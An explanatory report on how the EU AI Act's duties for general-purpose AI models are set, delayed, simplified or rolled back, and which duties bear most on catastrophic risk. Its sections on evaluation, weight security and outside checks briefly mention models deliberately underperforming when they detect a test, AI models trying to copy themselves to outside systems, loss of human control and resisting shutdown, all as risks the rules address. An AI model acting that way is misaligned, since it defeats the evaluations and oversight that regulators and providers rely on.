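# How rules for general-purpose AI models are delayed, simplified and rolled back after enactment

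## What the law asks of general-purpose AI models, and how it can change

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes rules that get stricter as the use gets riskier, from light transparency duties to bans. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, wherever that company has its headquarters.

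Legislators finished the Act in 2024, but its chapter on general-purpose models states duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to later documents. The starting dates, the threshold that decides who has the heavier duties, and how vigorously the rules are enforced can also change, some by a vote of the legislature and some without one. In July 2026 the EU published its first amendments to the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Politicians and companies call such changes delay, simplification or deregulation, depending on their views, and the labels are a poor guide to what a provider still has to do.

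### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend the proposal and must both agree to it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026. The legislative record at europeansources.info shows that Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May.

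The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission rather than an independent regulator. Article 3 of the Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission, according to the consolidated text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and national authorities can only ask it to act. The same institution therefore proposes amendments to the Act, publishes the official interpretation of it, judges whether industry's compliance code is good enough and decides whom to investigate.

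Two advisory bodies have smaller roles. The European Artificial Intelligence Board consists of representatives of the member states. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model is dangerous.

### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep an up-to-date technical file on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and to give the file to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honouring rightholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template.

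Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this requirement and from the two documentation duties, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. These exemptions do not apply to second-tier models.

The second tier covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm arising from the most capable general-purpose models. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain". The most serious systemic risks are catastrophic ones, such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

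Article 51 places a model in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the "high impact capabilities" condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, but the model stays in the tier unless the Commission accepts the argument.

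Article 55 then adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from developing, releasing or using the model.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect both the model and the hardware that holds it with adequate cybersecurity.

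The second tier's duties are heavier than the first tier's and different in kind. Article 53 requires providers to produce documents and a copyright policy. It does not require them to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or to do anything about it. Only Article 55 does, which makes the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52 unusually important. Moving a model from the second tier to the first removes all four Article 55 duties without amending that article.

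### The calendar

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts began to apply at different times. The European Commission defends this staged start as a way to learn from the first rules before the later ones apply. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because Article 113 set an earlier date for the chapter containing the duties but not for the fines or the Commission's powers to investigate.

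For twelve months, providers had legal duties that the Commission had no legal power to enforce. The legislators had written this gap into the Act, so observing it did not weaken the law. The AI Office gave a little more leeway to companies that had signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet the duties. The European Commission announced that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

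Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. A model released in the last week of July 2025 therefore gets about two extra years to comply compared with one released a week later. The 2026 amendments did not change any of these dates, although they moved the separate dates for high-risk AI systems.

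### Why the detail comes later

Article 55 sets no numerical requirements. Providers must test with tools "reflecting the state of the art", secure their models to an "adequate level" and report incidents "without undue delay". Article 73, by contrast, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems: at most fifteen days in the ordinary case, ten after a death, and two after a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The legislators left such deadlines out of the statute for general-purpose models, so any figure has to come from a lower-ranking instrument.

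There are decent reasons for leaving technical details out of the law. Methods of testing models become outdated quickly, and a law that named a particular test in 2024 would have tied providers to it long after better ones existed. The Commission must update the chapter's one hard technical figure, the 10^25 threshold, when necessary, for instance because of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Much of the relevant expertise is also outside government, so Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers and national authorities to help draw up codes of practice, with support from civil society, academia and independent experts.

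When Parliament voted, nobody could have said how much work Article 55 would require. One provider might read "adversarial testing" as an afternoon with a list of forbidden questions, and another as months of work by outside specialists with deep access to the model. Both readings more or less fit the words. Parliament and the Council left the choice between them to be made in later documents, and the companies that have to obey the rule help write some of them.

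As a fallback, the legislators allowed the Commission to impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. But Article 56 uses the word "may", so the Commission can choose not to.

### The layers of rule, from hardest to easiest to change

| Layer | Who can change it | What it settles for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | The duties, the maximum fines, the dates |
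| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, the criteria for designation, the contents of the documentation |
| Implementing act | The Commission, with a committee of member-state officials | How the Commission runs evaluations and fining proceedings; common rules if the code fails |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nothing yet |
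| Code of practice | Drafters whom the AI Office convenes; the Commission and the Board monitor the result | Practical measures for meeting Articles 53 and 55 |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Which models and companies the duties cover |
| Enforcement practice | The AI Office | Which breaches anyone pursues |

The statute is the hardest layer to change because two institutions with different electorates must agree, but it can change in about half a year when they do agree and a deadline is close. The original Act took about three years from proposal to signature. The 2026 amendments went much faster. The EU's data-protection authorities gave their opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law was in force on 27 July.

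Delegated acts are rules that the Commission adopts under a power in the statute, without a new law. Under Article 97, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament or the Council can then block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. A change to the compute threshold could therefore wait as long to take effect as the 2026 amendments spent in the legislature. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. Existing acts would stay in force, but any further change to the threshold would require a new law.

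The Commission also adopts implementing acts under powers in the statute. These acts deal with how a law works in practice, and a committee of national officials checks them. The Act lets Parliament veto delegated acts but not implementing acts.

The fourth layer is harmonised standards, which the Act provides for but which do not yet exist for general-purpose models. A company that follows such a technical standard gets a legal presumption of compliance, meaning that authorities start by assuming it has met the duties the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's researchers, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026. Experience with high-risk systems suggests a long wait. The standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for those systems, then an extended deadline of August 2025, and published their first harmonised standard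 under the Act in October 2026.

In the meantime, providers can use the code of practice, but it has little legal force and gives no presumption of compliance. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate that it meets its duties, or may ignore it and show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The code ranks above the guidelines here because it is harder to change, even though the guidelines apply to everyone and the code only to those who sign it. Rewriting the code takes a new round of drafting with companies and outside experts, followed by another review by the Commission and the Board. Under Article 96, the Commission can update its guidelines on its own initiative whenever it thinks an update is necessary.

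Guidelines are the European Commission's published interpretation of the Act. They don't bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that the guidelines place outside the rules therefore faces little risk in practice until a court disagrees, which can happen only if someone brings a case.

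Enforcement practice is the last thing that can change. The law says the Commission "may" request documents, evaluate a model and impose a fine, but no provision obliges it to do so in a particular case. The AI Office could decide to give incident reports less attention next year without a proposal, consultation or vote, and outsiders may not learn of the decision for a long time.

All these procedures slow down attempts to tighten the rules as much as attempts to loosen them. A majority in either the Parliament or the Council can block a change to the threshold, whether the change would raise or lower it. Leaving a rule as it is requires no procedure, so when a rule needs regular updating to stay effective, people who are content to let it become outdated have an advantage.

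### Five kinds of change

*Postponement* means setting a later date for a duty or its penalties without changing the duty itself. For example, the 2026 amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software from August 2026 to December 2027.

*Simplification* is a change that its sponsors say will cut the cost of compliance without reducing protection. For example, under the same amendments, companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise can document a high-risk system on a shorter form. A change counts as simplification under this definition even if it does reduce protection.

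*Rollback* is the removal or narrowing of a duty or of the power to enforce it. Until July 2026 the Act obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. Companies must now only "support the development" of that understanding, and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. By the definitions here, this change is a rollback, although it was presented as simplification. The preamble to the amending law describes all its changes as easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection".

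*Non-enforcement* means leaving a duty in force without checking for breaches or penalising them. For example, a provider might report a serious incident four months late, and the AI Office might file the report without asking any questions.

*Drift* occurs when a rule loses effect because the world changes while the text does not. The compute threshold is the obvious candidate. The European Commission explains systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", but the threshold is fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations. If developers learn to reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, a model as dangerous as one that the law presumed to carry systemic risk in 2024 could fall below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to notice it first. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the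 AI Act*, a fact page for providers, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

These categories overlap. A postponement that legislators renew every two years has the same effect as a repeal. If a rule goes unenforced for long enough, that becomes an argument for rollback, since critics can easily say that a rule nobody applies has no purpose. Drift can also widen a law's reach. If computing power grows cheaper and developers keep using more of it, models well behind the frontier will pass 10^25 floating-point operations and become subject to duties that legislators meant for the most advanced models.

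*Erosion* means any of the five when it reduces what a provider must do, must prove or stands to lose. Letting a company file one form instead of two identical ones, for example, is not erosion, because it saves money and the public loses nothing.

### Five questions for detecting erosion

Five questions separate erosion from mere tidying. Has the change altered

1. what a provider must do,
2. which providers must do it,
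3. from what date,
4. how anyone checks, or
5. what a breach costs?

If the answer to every question is no, the change is probably cosmetic. If any answer is yes and the change favours the provider, it erodes the rules, and how seriously it does so needs to be assessed.

In an invented example, a law requires providers of the most capable models to report any serious incident within fifteen days or face a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The legislature then removes the fine but keeps the duty to report, the list of providers, the starting date, the fifteen-day deadline and the regulator's right to demand records. The responsible minister truthfully tells reporters that the deadline has not changed, even though missing it no longer carries a fine.

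The answer to the first four questions is no, and the answer to the fifth is yes. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could previously be fined up to €600 million for keeping silent, and now it can't be fined at all. Suppose an honest report would cost this provider €5 million in staff time, legal exposure and bad press, and it puts the chance of the regulator discovering a concealed incident at one in ten. Before the amendment, silence carried an expected fine of up to €60 million, and reporting was cheaper. After the amendment, silence is cheaper by €5 million. The provider may still report out of conscience, to protect its reputation or because another law requires it, but this law no longer gives it a financial reason to. The amendment is a rollback because it removes a power to enforce, and a severe one even though the wording of the duty hasn't changed.

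The answer to the fourth question is also likely to change later, even without another amendment. A regulator with few investigators and no prospect of imposing a fine has little reason to assign them to late reports, so it will tend to check less.

Small changes to the facts would put this case in a different category. If the legislature had suspended the fine until 2029, the case would be a postponement of penalties. It would be non-enforcement if the legislature had kept the fine but the regulator never imposed one, because the text would not change but providers would learn that they would not be fined for a breach. Each question therefore has to be asked about both the text and what happens in practice, since comparing versions of the statute alone cannot reveal non-enforcement or drift.

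The test detects the direction of a change but shows little about its size. A one-week delay to a deadline and the removal of a penalty each count as one yes. It also doesn't settle whether a change is a mistake. A duty can produce paperwork that nobody reads, and narrowing it might free a provider's safety staff for better work. That would still be erosion under the definition, and a sensible legislature might knowingly choose it.

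Judging whether a rule has been weakened requires something to compare it with. An amendment can be compared with the text it changes. A first code of practice or set of guidelines has no earlier version, and a stricter early draft was never law, so the only fair comparison is with the article the document is supposed to carry out. Where that article uses terms like "adequate" protection and "state of the art", reasonable people will disagree about whether the document falls short of it.

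## The duties that bear most on catastrophic risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published in July, gave Article 55's broad terms a more precise meaning. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments that cover the article's four duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

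Companies that sign the code must assess at least four risks for every model in the second tier: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers. The first three are catastrophic risks as this report defines them.

Signatories put most of their work into two documents. A *framework* describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models, and a *model report* explains why the company thinks a particular model is safe enough to release. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted and the model report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Companies publish summaries of both only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

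### Model evaluation

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The code also requires results to be accurate in the test setting, to give evidence of how the model behaves outside it, and to be reproducible by other researchers. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities they weren't looking for.

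The most important standard concerns *elicitation*, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. A model may fail a task when asked once in plain words but succeed when it has software tools, more computing time or several attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, for example, that Anthropic reported some results for five attempts at a task in its biological and chemical tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. Otherwise, a provider can miss a dangerous capability that a determined criminal group would soon find.

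Evaluation could prevent a catastrophe by revealing a dangerous ability while the provider still controls who can use the model. Something like this happened in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them, some for under $50 a run. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos was among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The Commission had no enforcement powers at the time, so the case is stronger evidence that evaluation is useful than that the law is effective.

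Evaluating a model protects people only if someone acts on the result. A provider could test a model thoroughly, record that it can help a novice build a weapon, and release it immediately without breaching the duty to evaluate.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

The duty to act comes from the second item in Article 55, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Under the code, a provider decides whether to proceed by identifying the risks, analysing each one and judging whether it is acceptable. If any risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must complete the process before placing the model on the market.

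To decide what is acceptable, the provider defines measurable tiers of capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a model at one tier might save an expert some time, while a model at a higher tier could guide a novice through every step. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would require. The provider must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail.

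A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, until safeguards have reduced the risks. Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them.

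This duty could prevent a catastrophe most directly, because it is the only one that requires a provider to keep a dangerous model away from the public. But the provider defines the risk tiers, chooses the safety margin and judges its own model against them. The code sets no maximum level of risk and lets a provider express its estimate as a single word such as "moderate". Two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions and each write a plausible justification.

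The AI Office does not approve models before release. A provider must finalise its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market and send it to the Office within five business days. The model report, which contains the case for releasing that model, is due only by the day of release. A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends a shorter interim report. For its most capable models, the provider must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

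### Outside evaluation

An appendix to the code requires qualified external evaluators to test a model in addition to the provider's own staff. Article 55 itself does not mention external evaluators. The evaluators must be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management. The provider must give them adequate time and access. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

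The first of two exemptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that the provider can treat as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and there must be no other reason to expect greater danger. The exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing product. A model that clearly advances the frontier should not qualify, because its scores would be higher.

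The second exemption is harder to defend. A provider can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched for them early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any qualified ones. It must explain this in the model report and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The requirement is therefore weakest when qualified evaluators are scarce, because providers can use the exemption more often.

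After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and they normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

Outside testing can catch a danger that the provider's staff missed or played down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check whether a developer ran its own tests properly from those that test its safety claims with different methods. The first kind can expose careless work or weak reasoning, but only the second is likely to find a danger that the developer's tests were not designed to detect. In either case, the provider includes any available outside report in its model report, subject to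 confidentiality, but the evaluator cannot veto the provider's decision.

### Security of model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. A thief can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without the provider's filters or monitoring, and nobody can recall the copy. Securing the weights could therefore prevent a catastrophe by keeping the other safeguards in place.

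Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code requires each signatory to name the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

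A state intelligence service could easily exceed that budget. Signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do. For the most capable models, this arguably includes states, though the code does not name them. The specific security measures include a register of every stored copy of a model, encryption, background checks, isolated environments for running models, and a review at least every six months of who has access.

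The duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It also ends when a provider publishes its model's weights, since they no longer need protection from theft. The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on the provider's earlier judgement that publication was an acceptable risk.

### Serious-incident reporting

Providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The code supplies the deadlines that the statute left out:

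| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The four deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved or, where the link is uncertain, reasonably suspects it. Three of them match the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is an addition. The provider must also send an update at least every four weeks while a case is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

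An incident report usually comes too late to prevent the harm it describes, but it can prevent a repetition if the AI Office or another provider learns of the weakness in time. Smaller incidents can also be early signs of larger ones, which is the strongest reason to think this duty bears on catastrophic risk.

But the statutory definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke covers only incidents that led to actual harm, such as a death or a disruption. If a model gave a user working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, and the police arrested the user before he could make it, the code would call this a near miss. The near miss should lead the provider to reconsider its risk assessment, and the AI Office may learn of it through an updated model report, but none of the four deadlines would apply. The code requires near-miss data in an incident report only when the near miss is connected to a serious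 incident.

### Duties that serve other ends

The duties that apply to every general-purpose model do much less to prevent catastrophes. For example, under the code's copyright commitment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to identify and respect rightholders' opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This protects authors and publishers, but it is very unlikely to stop a cyberattack.

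The public summary of training content has a little more safety value. A researcher might learn from it that a developer had used large amounts of biological data, and ask why. But the developer does not have to remove anything because of the summary, and a model can be dangerous because of how it combines ordinary scientific text. Developers of second-tier models must describe the training data in the model report anyway.

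The technical file is the most useful of the three, because it could help the AI Office notice a first-tier model that belongs in the second tier. Documentation for companies that build on a model can also prevent accidents, though mostly ordinary ones. Abolishing the training summary would be erosion as defined above, and a real loss to rightholders, but it would hardly affect catastrophic risk.

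### What experts expected to work

Before the code existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts which measures would reduce systemic risk. They listed 27 measures from the literature and refined the list after a workshop. They then invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks and discrimination, and 76 completed the survey.

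The experts rated each measure against four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health and safety, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The survey asked them to assume that the law required every measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. Eight measures did best overall. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most favourable result across the four kinds of harm.

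| Measure in the survey | Experts who agreed it would work | Closest requirement in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Incident reporting, but with little on near misses |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Risk assessment |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Non-retaliation, as an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Outside assessment of testing procedures | 63–83% | External assurance "as appropriate" |
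| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | Outside evaluation, with two exemptions |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | Allocation of responsibility for risk |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by a third party | 51–78% | Acceptance criteria, set by the provider |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | An example of a possible safeguard |

Nearly two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits in their ten measures. Their views on protecting model weights were mixed. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

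The differences between the measures in the survey and the code's requirements matter more than the exact percentages. Incident reporting ranked highest, but the experts rated a broader version than Article 55 requires, one that included near misses and intelligence about cyber threats. They liked the comparison with aviation, where reports of near misses allow airlines to fix faults before a crash. The thresholds they rated would be set by a standards body or regulator, and crossing one would immediately halt development or deployment, whereas the code lets each company write its own.

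The survey doesn't establish how well the measures work in practice. Only 7.9% of respondents came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, and half of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute. Loss of control was not among the four risks the experts rated. The experts were also told to assume that the measures would be carried out well, but some measures are much easier than others to do badly without anyone noticing, and this may be the largest difference between them. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may have led to overestimates of the practical effects, and call for data on incident rates and safety outcomes.

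### How companies perform

Later studies of what companies have written and done show that the best companies do much better than the rest but still fall short of a good standard.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria for risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company with the median score could have tripled it, to 54%, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion. The companies did better on governance, where the highest score was 49%, than on analysing and evaluating risks, where it was 28%.

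These scores measure documents, and the study assumes, but does not show, that better frameworks reduce risk. It is safer to conclude that scores are low overall than to rank individual companies, because evaluators disagree about the order. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, at 21% to 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute covers companies' practices as well as their written commitments. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, two months before the Commission could enforce the duties. Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, ranked last overall, and the reviewers urged it to publish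 a full safety framework.

The reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. They found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. They also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. If that finding is right, a provider's own acceptance criteria may become less reliable as competition increases.

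There is less evidence on compliance with the code itself. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the public documents of more than a dozen companies with the measures in the code's third draft. It collects passages relevant to each measure and states that it is not an assessment of legal compliance. A matching passage shows that a company has described a practice, but not whether the company follows it.

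### The case for putting outside checks first

A provider chooses and runs its own tests, decides what level of danger is acceptable, judges whether its model meets that level, and writes the report. The report must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. But the samples can't show that an attack works if the provider never tried it.

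The people making these choices work for a company that gains from an early release. Even an honest safety team under pressure can stop testing once the results look acceptable, and it may not think of the test that would have shown otherwise. Three civil society groups argue in an open letter, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the EU must build the capacity to verify providers' claims because the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations.

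On this view, outside checks matter most because the value of every other duty depends on them. A risk assessment is only as reliable as the test results behind it, and a security programme's weaknesses may not show until somebody tries to break in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore covers third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices as a whole, not just of individual models.

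Critics can reply that outside evaluators are not yet able to do this job. They often work with limited access, little technical information and short deadlines. The code provides for "adequate" access but does not define it for each kind of test. There are few qualified evaluators, and the experts in the 2024 survey pointed to a lack of standard methods. A hurried outside test that finds no problems could even do harm by making a doubtful release look independently approved.

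The objection about access describes the situation accurately, but it mostly supports a stricter duty, because providers control access and could grant more of it now. Greater access does create a security risk, since each additional person who can reach a model's internals is another possible source of a leak. Secure facilities on the provider's premises could reduce that risk, though working there would be less convenient and less independent.

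Immature methods are a problem for all evaluation, including the provider's own. If nobody knows how to measure whether a model would resist being shut down, a result from the provider's staff deserves no more trust than an outsider's, and probably less, because their employer has an interest in the answer. Two teams using different imperfect methods are also more likely to find a problem than one team working alone.

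The staff shortage is a more serious problem, but a rough calculation suggests it is manageable. Suppose ten providers each release three models a year, each model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of the four named risks, and each evaluation takes one team 20 business days. That makes 120 evaluations and 2,400 team-days a year, or full-time work for about eleven teams. The work would take more teams in practice, because releases come in clusters and evaluators need time to develop new tests, but the profession would still be small compared with financial auditing.

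A stronger objection is that outside evaluators provide information, and the provider remains free to disagree with them. If an evaluator found that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the finding would protect the public only if the provider had a duty to respond or the AI Office stepped in. The Commission has its own powers to evaluate and restrict models, but it would have much less to enforce if providers had no duty to mitigate risk. Outside checks therefore matter less than that duty, though they make it far more credible.

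Employees, who already have access, can provide another outside check. For example, they can report that managers ignored a bad test result, which no outside test of the model would show. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter considered existing legal protection inadequate, so they recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated whistleblower channel that allows anonymous communication.

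### A ranking of the duties

The most useful way to rank the duties is by how much catastrophic risk would rise if the law dropped only that duty. This depends partly on what companies would do anyway, since a duty adds little if every provider would fulfil it out of self-interest, however important the activity is.

| Rank | Duty | Main reason for its place | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk assessment and mitigation | Only this duty requires a provider to hold back or change a dangerous model | Fairly high |
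| 2 | Outside evaluation | It tests claims that otherwise rest on the provider's word | Moderate |
| 3 | Security of model weights | A theft is irreversible and defeats the other safeguards | Low |
| 4 | The provider's own model evaluation | It is essential, but leading companies already do much of it | Low |
| 5 | Incident reporting | It mostly begins after harm has occurred | Moderate |
| 6 | Technical documentation | It helps the regulator to check the other duties | Fairly high |
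| 7 | Training summary and copyright policy | They mainly serve rightholders | High |

Providers must find a danger before they can manage it, but their own evaluation ranks only fourth because the duty to assess risk already forces signatories to test their models. They can't set measurable risk tiers, as that duty requires, without testing. Removing the separate duty to evaluate would mainly lower the quality of the tests, and would do the most harm at companies that now test little. The ranking assumes that either providers' own evaluation or outside evaluation could be removed without the other. If legislators deleted the duty to evaluate altogether, outside evaluation would also lose much of its legal basis.

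Security is the hardest duty to rank. Companies already have commercial reasons to protect their model weights, so a legal duty adds less. But those reasons cover only the company's own losses, and a stolen model could do far more harm to the public than to the company. If theft by a state is the most likely route to catastrophe, security should rank first, and the code's minimum standard is too low. The experts' mixed ratings don't settle the ranking, partly because they covered harms such as bias, where theft matters little.

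Incident reporting ranks lower here than in the survey because Article 55 requires less than the experts had in mind. If providers had to report near misses within days, incident reporting could rank second or third.

No study has yet shown that any of these duties reduced the number of dangerous incidents. The ranking is based on causal reasoning, one survey and several assessments of company practice, most of which predate enforcement. The gap between the first five places and the last is well supported, but the order of the middle three could easily change with better evidence.

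## The code of practice: settling the detail after the law passed

The code of practice introduced outside evaluators, a five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights and a hypothetical attacker with €1 million to spend, none of which Article 55 mentions. Its drafters finished it eleven months after the Act entered into force, so companies, campaigners and governments could keep bargaining over what the duties would require long after Parliament and the Council had voted.

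### How one clause became two pages

The Washington think tank CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the Act is a kind of product-safety law and relies heavily on harmonised standards for its detail. For general-purpose models, Article 56 provides for a code that puts Articles 53 and 55 into practice. The code must identify the types of systemic risk and keep its measures proportionate to them, and it may exempt smaller companies from some reporting.

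Incident reporting shows how the code filled in detail that the Act left open. The Act requires providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) kept that phrase and added only that the acceptable delay depends on how serious the incident is, whether it is ongoing and whether anyone outside the company can respond. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expanded the clause into more than two pages that a compliance officer can check line by line. It set deadlines of two to fifteen days, "save in exceptional circumstances", and listed nine items of information to record, including the chain of events and the root cause. Companies must also look for incidents in police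 reports, news coverage and research papers, as well as in their own records.

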